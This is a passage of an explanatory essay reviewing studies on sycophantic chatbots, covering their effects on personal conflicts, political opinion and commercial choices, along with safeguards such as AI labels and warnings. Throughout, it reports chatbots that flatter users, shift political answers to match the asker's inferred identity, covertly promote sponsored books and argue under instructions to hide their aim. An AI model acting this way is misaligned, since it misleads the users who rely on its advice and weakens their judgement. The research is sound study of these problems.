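Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants with imagined quarrels also wrote to the other person, and about 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people had already made up their minds about them.

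Neither a warm tone nor believing that the reply came from an AI made a difference to these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it still influenced them, much as Jones and colleagues' students followed an adviser they said they wouldn't rely on in real life.

One possible reason for the effect is that the flattering AI rarely mentioned the other side. In an earlier version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), fewer than 10% of the flattering AI's messages in the live conversations considered the other person's perspective. The man would hear a lot about his own frustration but almost nothing about how his brother-in-law felt in front of the children.

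Participants rated the approving AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. These differences are modest and self-reported, and the researchers didn't observe whether anybody came back.

### Whom would they have asked instead?

Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* objects that the harm depends on what people would otherwise have done. Someone who has quarrelled with a relative is more likely to ask a spouse or a friend, who might take their side even more readily than a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' judgements mostly with those of strangers on the internet, and in the live conversations the disapproving AI was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither comparison shows whether a chatbot does more harm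 than the advice people would otherwise get.

The experiments measured the difference between approval and disapproval well, and the objection doesn't change that. But we can't tell from it whether the man would be better off without the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. So part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic. But the two studies measured different things, and people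 can feel less inclined to apologise without blaming the other person more.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, a neutral or a challenging AI, and the rest had none. By the end, people who used the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others.

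This suggests that, over three weeks, the flattering AI added to people's conversations with friends without replacing them. But the researchers decided how often participants used it, so the study can't show whom people stop asking when they start using a chatbot on their own initiative. Answering Tappin's question requires records of what people did before and after they started, and he notes that even these will be hard to interpret once friends are consulting chatbots too.

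### Choosing between three chatbots

In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 participants each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three AIs, in random order. All three ran on GPT-4o and were labelled only A, B and C. One flattered users by affirming their views, one stayed impartial and one questioned their views. Participants then picked the AI they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random.

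People who chose the flattering AI were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that it was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. About the same share said their choice gave the most useful advice, whichever AI they picked.

People don't usually go to an AI for understanding. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI, and practical advice about equally from both. But in a separate experiment, people who discussed a problem with a flattering AI felt more understood than people who used a neutral one, and rated its practical advice no better. So someone may turn to a chatbot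 for advice and return because it is comforting.

The three weeks of conversations had a similar result. People with the flattering AI said more often that they intended to act on its advice. Their liking for it depended mainly on feeling understood, and there was no sign that the AI made them surer of their views. However, after only three exchanges with each AI, nearly half of the 500 did not choose the flattering one.

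### When the choice has consequences

People can say they would like to continue a conversation without having to do so, so Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices with real consequences. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or how to invest some money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering one.

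After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. The stakes were real but small, since the choice decided only which chatbot they would talk to for a few minutes.

Participants wanted the same chatbot again 65% of the time. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more flattering chatbot again than the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found the flattering one slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. The underlying model mattered more, as people were about 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

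The result doesn't show that people dislike flattery, because the ordinary chatbot flattered them too. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's chatbots may already agree with users about as much as users want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found something similar. In that study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated the two versions instructed to flatter no higher than the ordinary version. They rated the version instructed to put accuracy first lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary one for trust.

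In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user keep arguing for wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%. People therefore gave their worst ratings to the version that was hardest to talk out of a right answer. But they rated it after discussing opinions, so they couldn't have seen this strength. Its bluntness may also have put them off, as well as its disagreement.

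Extra flattery removed a benefit of talking to a chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Compared with no chatbot, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in people's choices. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

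An adviser can slant its answers towards the user and still leave them better informed, because some of what it tells them is new. Two mathematical analyses show that this depends on how the user interprets the slant.

### How agreement can mislead a careful person

In both analyses, the user reasons perfectly from the evidence but treats the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence. Neither assumes that the user wants to be right or looks for flattery.

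Suppose the man has no idea whether foreigners or importers pay the steel tariff, and guesses that foreigners do. He asks the chatbot for news about it. Some items suggest that foreigners pay, such as a foreign mill cutting its prices, and others suggest that importers do, such as an American manufacturer raising its prices. Suppose that 60% of all items point to importers, the correct answer, and 40% point to foreigners. Each item that points to importers should then multiply the odds that importers pay by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each item that points to foreigners should divide them by 1.5.

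A chatbot that picks 50 items at random will typically show him 30 that point to importers and 20 that point to foreigners. Each of the ten extra items multiplies the odds by 1.5, bringing them to about 58 to 1, so he ends up 98% sure of the right answer.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a flatterer that produces examples as though the user's guess were correct. A man who guesses that foreigners pay a tariff then sees 50 items, of which 30 support his guess and 20 suggest that importers pay, and he becomes 98% sure that he is right. Had he guessed importers, he would have become 98% sure of that. If half of all such users guess right, half are still right after 50 items, but all of them are nearly certain.

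*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the flatterer that never says anything false. It looks up two true items each time and shows the one that better suits the user's opinion. Each item has a 60% chance of pointing to importers, so both do only 36% of the time, and the flatterer can show the man something that suits him the other 64%. If he sticks to his guess that foreigners pay, then of 50 items he will typically see 32 for foreigners and 18 for importers. Those true items leave him 99.7% sure that foreigners pay.

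Now suppose he knows exactly how this chatbot chooses items. It would show him an agreeable item 84% of the time if he were right and 64% if he were wrong, so an agreeable item is only weak evidence that he is right. It would show him a contradicting item 16% of the time if he were right and 36% if he were wrong, so each one more than halves the odds that he is right. He should now conclude from the same 50 items that importers pay.

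| How the chatbot picks its items | For foreigners | For importers | What the man concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 30 | 98% sure that importers pay |
| As if his guess were correct | 30 | 20 | 98% sure that foreigners pay |
| The more agreeable of two true items | 32 | 18 | 99.7% sure that foreigners pay |
| The more agreeable of two true items, and he knows it | 32 | 18 | 99.7% sure that importers pay |

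The same reasoning made the pro-tariff chatbot most convincing when it conceded that importers pay. To explain their results, Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that users can allow for the flattery they expect from a chatbot, and that only an unexpected amount misleads them. In their experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly, which fits this explanation, though frequent users may also differ in other ways.

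Real users don't know exactly how a chatbot chooses what to tell them, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may flatter them but have to work out how often it does. The researchers counted how many users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood in conversations of 100 rounds. Forewarned users did so much less often than unsuspecting ones, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot could invent evidence, fewer forewarned users were misled by one that flattered them nearly all the time than by one that did so about half the time, because constant flattery is easier to detect.

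Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis with a number game in which 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 while an AI showed them further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "going up in twos" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged but get no closer to the rule.

When the AI showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, but only 5.9% did when GPT-5.1 chose the sequences without special instructions. Over three rounds, average confidence fell by 57 points out of 100 with the random sequences but rose by five with GPT-5.1. Most participants with GPT-5.1 missed the rule because they didn't see the examples that would have proved them wrong. A wish to be told they were right can't easily explain the result, because the game was short and abstract and nobody had any loyalty to "going up in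 twos".

### A taste for agreement, or an inability to see it?

People may return to a flatterer because they enjoy agreement and don't much care whether they deserve it, or because they can't tell flattery from fair judgement. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the flattering and unflattering AIs as objective at the same rate. Flattery can be hard to spot because it often sounds impartial. When a user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model replied that the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

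However, the evidence for the claim about objectivity is weak. In the 2025 version of the paper, 7% of participants' written comments on the flattering AI mentioned objectivity or fairness, compared with 8% for the other AI. These figures show only that few people volunteered an opinion on the subject.

The trust ratings are better evidence that people don't see the flattery as a fault. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how capable, dependable and truthful the AI was, among other things, and combined the answers into two scores. The flattering AI scored higher on both. Somebody who knowingly gave up honesty for comfort would probably call the flattering AI more pleasant, but not more capable. People who thought their adviser was objective were also more influenced by its approval, though some of them may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

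People notice that a flattering AI agrees with them. After three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the flattering AI as more validating than the other two. Dan Jurafsky, Cheng's senior co-author, says users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more certain of their own morality.

People can reasonably take an AI's agreement as a sign of good judgement. Suppose a man is 80% sure that he was right to shout. Before he gives the AI's opinion any weight, an AI that agrees with him looks 80% likely to be right, and one that disagrees looks 20% likely. The flatterer would therefore seem more accurate to him even if he took no pleasure in its agreement. This reasoning only goes wrong if the AI would have agreed with him whatever he had done.

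The choice data suggest that most people like agreement, but not very strongly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people had little reason to think that any of the three AIs gave better advice, so even a slight preference for the friendlier one could decide their choice. The 54.6% majority for it therefore doesn't show what people would give up for agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where people could sometimes tell whether a conversation had helped, more flattery did not increase demand for the AI.

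The evidence suggests that people return to a flattering AI more because they can't see the problem with its advice than because they strongly prefer flattery. This conclusion is best supported for decisions whose results can be checked. In quarrels, people seldom find out what an apology would have achieved, so they have little chance to learn that the flattering AI gave worse advice, and they can choose an adviser by taste alone.

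A direct test would repeat the choice between three AIs, but label the one instructed to agree with participants. Many people should switch to another AI if they mainly fail to see the flattery, and stay if they mainly enjoy it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that preferences would shift, just as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

Two extreme cases suggest that suspecting a chatbot of flattery may not be enough to protect people from it. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe through conversations with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe, and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues note that both men came to suspect their chatbots of flattering them but kept using them. Like the simulated users who had a warning, they knew that the chatbot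 might be flattering them but not how much of what it said to disregard.

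## Will AI advisers pull people's opinions together or apart?

Torres and Brooks each came to believe something that hardly anybody else believed. If chatbots led millions of users astray, each in a different direction, people would agree about less and less. But a few companies supply most of the chatbots people use, and if those chatbots tell everybody much the same thing, they could bring people's opinions closer together. The outcome depends partly on what the companies find worth selling.

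### A market for reasons

*The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2022) begins with a limit on wishful thinking. You can't decide to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, however much somebody pays you. People who want to believe something have to find reasons that seem good to them.

Someone with an unusual wish, such as a drug addict who wants to believe he has no problem, has to find those reasons alone. When millions of people share a wish, such as to think that the other party is dangerous, others compete for money, attention and admiration by producing reasons for them. Williams compares this to food, which everybody eats but only some people produce. The producers work more like lawyers than researchers, but they have to look impartial, because a reason is useless to someone who knows it is false.

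His main example is American political media. Fox News set out to attract conservatives, and its regular audience grew by about half between 2000 and 2004, while other cable news channels' audiences didn't grow. MSNBC responded in 2006 by trying to attract liberals. Such outlets seldom need to lie, because they can choose which true stories to cover. Newspapers, for instance, give more space to scandals in the party most of their readers oppose.

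Readers seem to drive much of the slant in newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that a newspaper's slant follows the politics of its audience, and that after accounting for audience and region, two papers with the same owner are no more alike than two picked at random. Williams calls his account speculative and grants that people may choose agreeable sources because they think them more reliable. But partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which is hard to explain if they only want the truth.

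A chatbot could be a very good producer in this market because it can write reasons for a belief that only one person wants to hold, without needing a large audience that agrees. If a man wants to believe he was right to insult his brother-in-law, a chatbot might tell him so, which no television channel ever did.

### Why Williams expects chatbots to differ

In a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, Williams nevertheless argues that chatbots move influence back towards experts. Social media let people bypass editors and other gatekeepers and spread ideas that elites had kept out of view. It also rewarded posters with likes for pleasing their audience. According to *Anti-social media*, a summary of the essay on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he calls chatbots "a kind of anti-social media".

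The two arguments are compatible, because the 2022 theory implies only that producers supply what sells. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's view that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and that partisan or false answers would make the product worse. The companies also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Most customers don't buy a chatbot for its politics, and the same system has to help them with code, tax forms and back pain.

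The number of producers matters too. Williams's 2022 paper notes that anybody can start a blog or a YouTube channel, so every audience can have its own supplier, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. Matthews's *Pro-social media*, on which Williams's essay builds, compares AI with American television in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, no network had much to gain by being different. Matthews calls such media "converging", and social media and the printing press "diverging".

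A chatbot also gives everybody much the same answer until they tell it something about themselves. Matthews's example is Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot and killed in her car in Minneapolis. X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok's answer was no, which many conservatives in the discussion didn't want to hear.

Williams thinks chatbots may also persuade people better than human experts do, because they can answer each person's particular objection, don't get tired, and don't make people feel looked down on. But he expects only a modest effect on politics. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in how people get information.

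In Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, he calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests most heavily on his own extensive use of chatbots. He also warns that experts are sometimes biased or wrong, and that if everybody consults the same few systems, fewer people may hold the unusual opinions that could correct the experts.

### Simulated users

In an article of 28 March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to measure whether chatbots pull people's opinions together or apart. He took data on people's political opinions from the Cooperative Election Study, a US survey. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reprints a passage in which he groups TikTok with the printing press, because both gave radical voices an audience. He thinks chatbots are more like radio and television, which were so expensive that elites and experts controlled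 them.

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, gives a critical account of Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). The users in the analysis were language models playing people. Burn-Murdoch gave half of them opinions based on the survey data and the other half none, then had them discuss political subjects with several leading chatbots. He calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's initial opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). The chatbots pulled users away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Burn-Murdoch placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right.

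This analysis didn't measure changes in real people's opinions. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% doesn't follow from the study Burn-Murdoch cites for it, which tested chatbots instructed to persuade people. He adds that nobody has shown that one language model's effect on another resembles its effect on a person, and that the analysis leaves out sycophancy.

The averaging also decides much of the result in advance. If $x$ is a user's opinion and $m$ is the chatbot's answer, the new opinion is

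$$x' = 0.8x + 0.2m$$

If two users' opinions are $G$ points apart, and they get answers $D$ points apart in the same direction, their new opinions will be $0.8G + 0.2D$ points apart. The table shows the results for users who start at 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot's answers to the two users | Their opinions afterwards | Gap (60 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to both | 26 and 74 | 48 |
| 90 to both | 34 and 82 | 48 |
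| 40 and 60 | 24 and 76 | 52 |
| 20 and 80, matching each user | 20 and 80 | 60 |
| 0 and 100, exaggerating each user's view | 16 and 84 | 68 |

Opinions therefore move closer together unless the chatbot's answers to different users differ at least as much as the users' own opinions do. The 20% affects only how fast opinions move. The simulation in effect tested whether chatbots give people of different politics more similar answers than those people would give on their own.

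The second row shows that a chatbot can unite people around an extreme opinion as easily as around a moderate one. The moderate answer isn't always the one experts give. Economists don't think that foreigners and importers each pay half of the steel tariff at the border. The formula also leaves out how certain people are. A user whose chatbot agrees with him stays at 80 in the table, but participants in Batista and Griffiths's number game grew more confident when they saw only examples that fitted their guess.

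### Answers that depend on who asks

The size of $D$ is therefore the important question, and it can be large. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put political questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 30,990 answers. Some questions came from Pew surveys, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They then asked the 500 most partisan survey questions again, adding one sentence before each in which the asker claimed a political identity.

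| Who the asker claims to be | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When askers claimed to be conservative, the models' answers moved about eight times as far as when they claimed to be progressive. One possible explanation is that the models already assume the asker is progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, and when no identity was given, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. When asked who was probably posing the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Models can be wrong about their own reasoning, but those that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right for a conservative, which would be surprising if their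 opinions were settled.

This weakens the case for convergence, because two people who state opposite political loyalties can get opposite answers. It doesn't show that chatbots exaggerate people's views. On a separate test that runs from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5's average score moved from −1.07 to +0.47 for a conservative asker, which a firm conservative would probably still find mild. Most users also don't tell a chatbot their party, though it may pick up hints over a long conversation.

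People can also push a chatbot by objecting to its answer. For *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado ran 2,400 simulated conversations on everyday subjects such as travel and writing, in which the user challenged the chatbot's first reply. Another model judged that the chatbot's next reply contained flattery in about 10% of cases for some models and more than half for others. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 tended to flatter more than older ones. But a chatbot can praise an objection without giving in to it. When the simulated user insisted on conspiracy theories, such as mind control through 5G, between 3% and 20% of replies gave some support to the idea, depending on the model. The experiment was informal, and the models date from about the middle of 2025.

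Chatbots seem to adapt their answers to the user more on opinions than on checkable facts. Most of the survey questions have no correct answer, so a model can agree with the asker without being wrong. The two partisan fact-checkers that He and colleagues built were still mostly accurate, and Grok and Perplexity usually agreed when both gave clear verdicts. People may therefore get the same answer from most chatbots about who pays the steel tariff, but an answer closer to their own view about whether the tariff is a good idea.

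### An opponent who isn't a person

Chatbots can also introduce people to opinions they would otherwise avoid. In the first of five experiments in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 608 Democrats and Republicans chose between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a set time. The researchers adjusted that time until participants found the two equally unpleasant, and participants had to go through with their last choice. On average, three minutes with a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes when an AI played the opponent. People were much less reluctant to talk to the AI, but they still found it unpleasant.

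In the second experiment, 500 partisans spent ten minutes questioning an AI about environmental policy while it played a member of the other party. Their estimates of the other party's opinions became more accurate, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards that party rose by 4.3 points out of 100. The AI wasn't very accurate as a Republican, scoring 3.1 out of 5 for environmental concern, compared with 3.7 for real Republicans. It still improved Democrats' estimates, because their own guesses were even further off.

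In a further experiment, 1,069 people talked for five minutes with either an AI opponent or a chatbot that debated cats and dogs. Afterwards, 67% of those who had talked with the AI opponent chose to talk to a real opponent rather than think about death, compared with 61% of the other group.

Most of the warmth faded within a week. Among 1,104 Democrats, those who had talked to an AI Republican felt nearly ten points warmer towards Republicans immediately afterwards than those who had discussed cats and dogs. A week later the difference was about one point, which could be chance, although a more sensitive analysis suggested that about a fifth of the effect had survived.

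*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* had 1,983 Americans each choose a political issue and discuss it with a chatbot, which posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. At the start, people rated their warmth towards their own party 47.5 points higher than their warmth towards the other. Compared with an ally who agreed, an opponent who agreed reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mostly because people warmed to the other party. An ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own. An opponent who disagreed also seemed to reduce the gap, but the effect disappeared among people who had noticed which side the chatbot took. A month later, no effect on warmth remained.

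These conversations changed how participants felt about their opponents for a while, but hardly moved their own positions on the issue. That may be because nobody had told these chatbots to persuade. ChatGPT did change minds when DiGiuseppe and Robison told it to argue for the economists' view. Participants also found the conversations that broke their expectations less satisfying, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little reason to offer such conversations unless users ask for them.

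These effects fade quickly, which supports a third expectation. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people follow little political news and public opinion is hard to change durably at scale. People who ask a chatbot about politics every day might be an exception, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

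### What could split the market

Williams's optimism depends on companies making their money by being accurate. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel doubt that this will last. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks it was earning revenue from them at an annual rate of more than $100 million. OpenAI says that the advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel see a different danger, that a company paid for attention will gradually favour whatever brings people back. They also point out that the encouraging results on conspiracy theories come from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge people.

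It isn't certain that flattery would bring people back. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra flattery didn't make people want the same chatbot again. But that was a choice about one short conversation, and a company with records of many millions of users could find and exploit a preference too small for an experiment to detect. Chatbots may also already leave people surer of themselves. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries in which social media was nearly three times as likely as AI to make users doubt their beliefs. This could mean that chatbots flatter people, or that they give them better reasons for beliefs that were right. In the same survey, 77% wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections.

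Some companies already sell chatbots to one political side. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) describes Enoch and Arya, two chatbots aimed at right-wing users. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on Christian values and conservative principles. A company can make such a chatbot cheaply by giving instructions to an existing model, as He and colleagues did, so partisan producers don't have to pay to train a leading model.

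But instructions don't always work. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in a Washington Post test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times more often than a right-leaning one. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often. The Decoder says this is probably because Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers. A conservative who buys Arya for its politics may therefore get a chatbot that answers much like the others.

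Owners can still shift a model's answers to some extent. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports how Grok answered 41 political questions under the different instructions that xAI, Musk's company, gave it over time. Changes to the instructions pushed the answers to the right, sometimes after Musk had complained. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's research, by contrast, newspapers' slant followed their readers rather than their owners. Because only a few large companies supply AI models, one owner's opinions can matter more than they did among hundreds of newspapers.

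Governments can apply pressure too. According to Brookings, an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" limits government purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but its list of ideological biases includes concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, suggests that chatbots that mislead people through "manipulated 'fact-checking'" may be breaking state law. In September 2026 the US government launched its own chatbot on America.gov. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions, but still corrected other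 claims of his.

Williams's 2022 paper mentions but sets aside the case of a single customer so powerful that others compete to justify what he wants to believe. A president pressuring a few AI companies would be a similar case. The pressure could even make chatbots more alike, if they all began to say less about the same subjects.

Attacks on chatbots' neutrality could also keep people apart, even if the chatbots don't change. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings of bias made ChatGPT up to 28% less persuasive. In Burn-Murdoch's formula, that would cut the chatbot's weight from 20% to about 14%. Two users who started 60 points apart and heard the same answer would then end up about 51 points apart instead of 48. Attacks of that strength would slow convergence without reversing it. They would do more damage if they persuaded each side to switch to its own chatbot and somebody managed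 to build chatbots that gave the two sides different answers.

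## Which safeguards against AI persuasion does the evidence support?

Companies and governments that can slant a chatbot's answers can also make chatbots safer to consult by using persuasion safeguards. These are design choices, tests, labels and rules that aim to limit AI's harmful influence on people's beliefs and choices. Some safeguards give users information, such as a warning or a source, and leave the judging to them, while others change the chatbot. A good safeguard should help people who can't tell good advice from bad, or who don't much care, without putting them off correct advice.

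### Telling people it is an AI

The simplest safeguard is a label that identifies a text or a chatbot as AI. A label can work only if people trust machines less than humans, or read more critically once they know the source is AI. Early experiments suggested that they might. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI than when the same arguments were attributed to a human. But people can rate an argument as weak and still shift their views towards its conclusion.

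*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels change how much a message shifts people's opinions. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the AI label changed that by about a tenth of a point compared with no label. The AI label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

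Labels also did not reduce persuasion in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it gave them little new information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

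Most people who open ChatGPT already know that its answers come from an AI. A label saying so doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, so it can't help people who are unable to tell, and it gives people who don't care no reason to start. Labels may be more useful on pictures or posts in a social media feed, where people often don't know who or what made them.

### Telling people what it is trying to do

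Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label together with the chatbot's real instructions: the policy it would argue for, the method it would use, and the order to hide its aim. Support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

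*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning in two experiments, in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that AI models make unintentional mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, in which case they may present only one side. Opinions moved by about 8.4 points without a warning, and warnings cut that movement by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

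DiGiuseppe and Robison, by contrast, found that a general notice about AI bias had no effect. Their notice described a flaw, that no AI system is perfectly neutral, while Orchinik and Rand's paragraph described a motive. Chatbots ordinarily show no motive, so describing one may give listeners a cue they rely on when judging people. The experiments also differed in other ways, including their topics and models.

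Disclosure did much less when people were shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent eBook readers each chose an eBook to keep from a catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Of the people using a search engine that listed these books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When people were warned beforehand and the books were marked "Sponsored", the chatbot figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

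People may have ignored the label because they didn't care whether a book was sponsored. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others, and ignoring the label did people little harm. When the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting, only about 5% of participants switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar instead. A chatbot that promoted painkillers or pensions would be a harder test of the label.

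| What people read before or during the conversation | Study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | Gallegos and colleagues; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detectable |
| No AI system is perfectly neutral | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detectable |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party, with facts about OpenAI's chief executive | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less |
| People can prompt an AI to persuade, and it may show one side | Orchinik and Rand | 46% less |
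| The AI's actual instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half |
| Some products are sponsored, and these are the ones | Salvi and colleagues | 55.5% chose one instead of 61.2%, possibly chance |

### The price of a warning

The successful warnings made people harder to persuade, but not necessarily better judges of arguments. Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against people's opinions on contested questions, where neither side is simply wrong, so their results can't show whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for what most economists believe, and their warning left more people with a misconception.

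Suppose a chatbot contradicts 100 people, 90 of them rightly and ten wrongly, and 40% of each group accept what it says. Then 36 people correct a mistake and four adopt a new one. A warning that halves the chatbot's influence would prevent two new mistakes, but also 18 corrections. It would help overall only if a new mistake did more than nine times as much harm as an uncorrected one.

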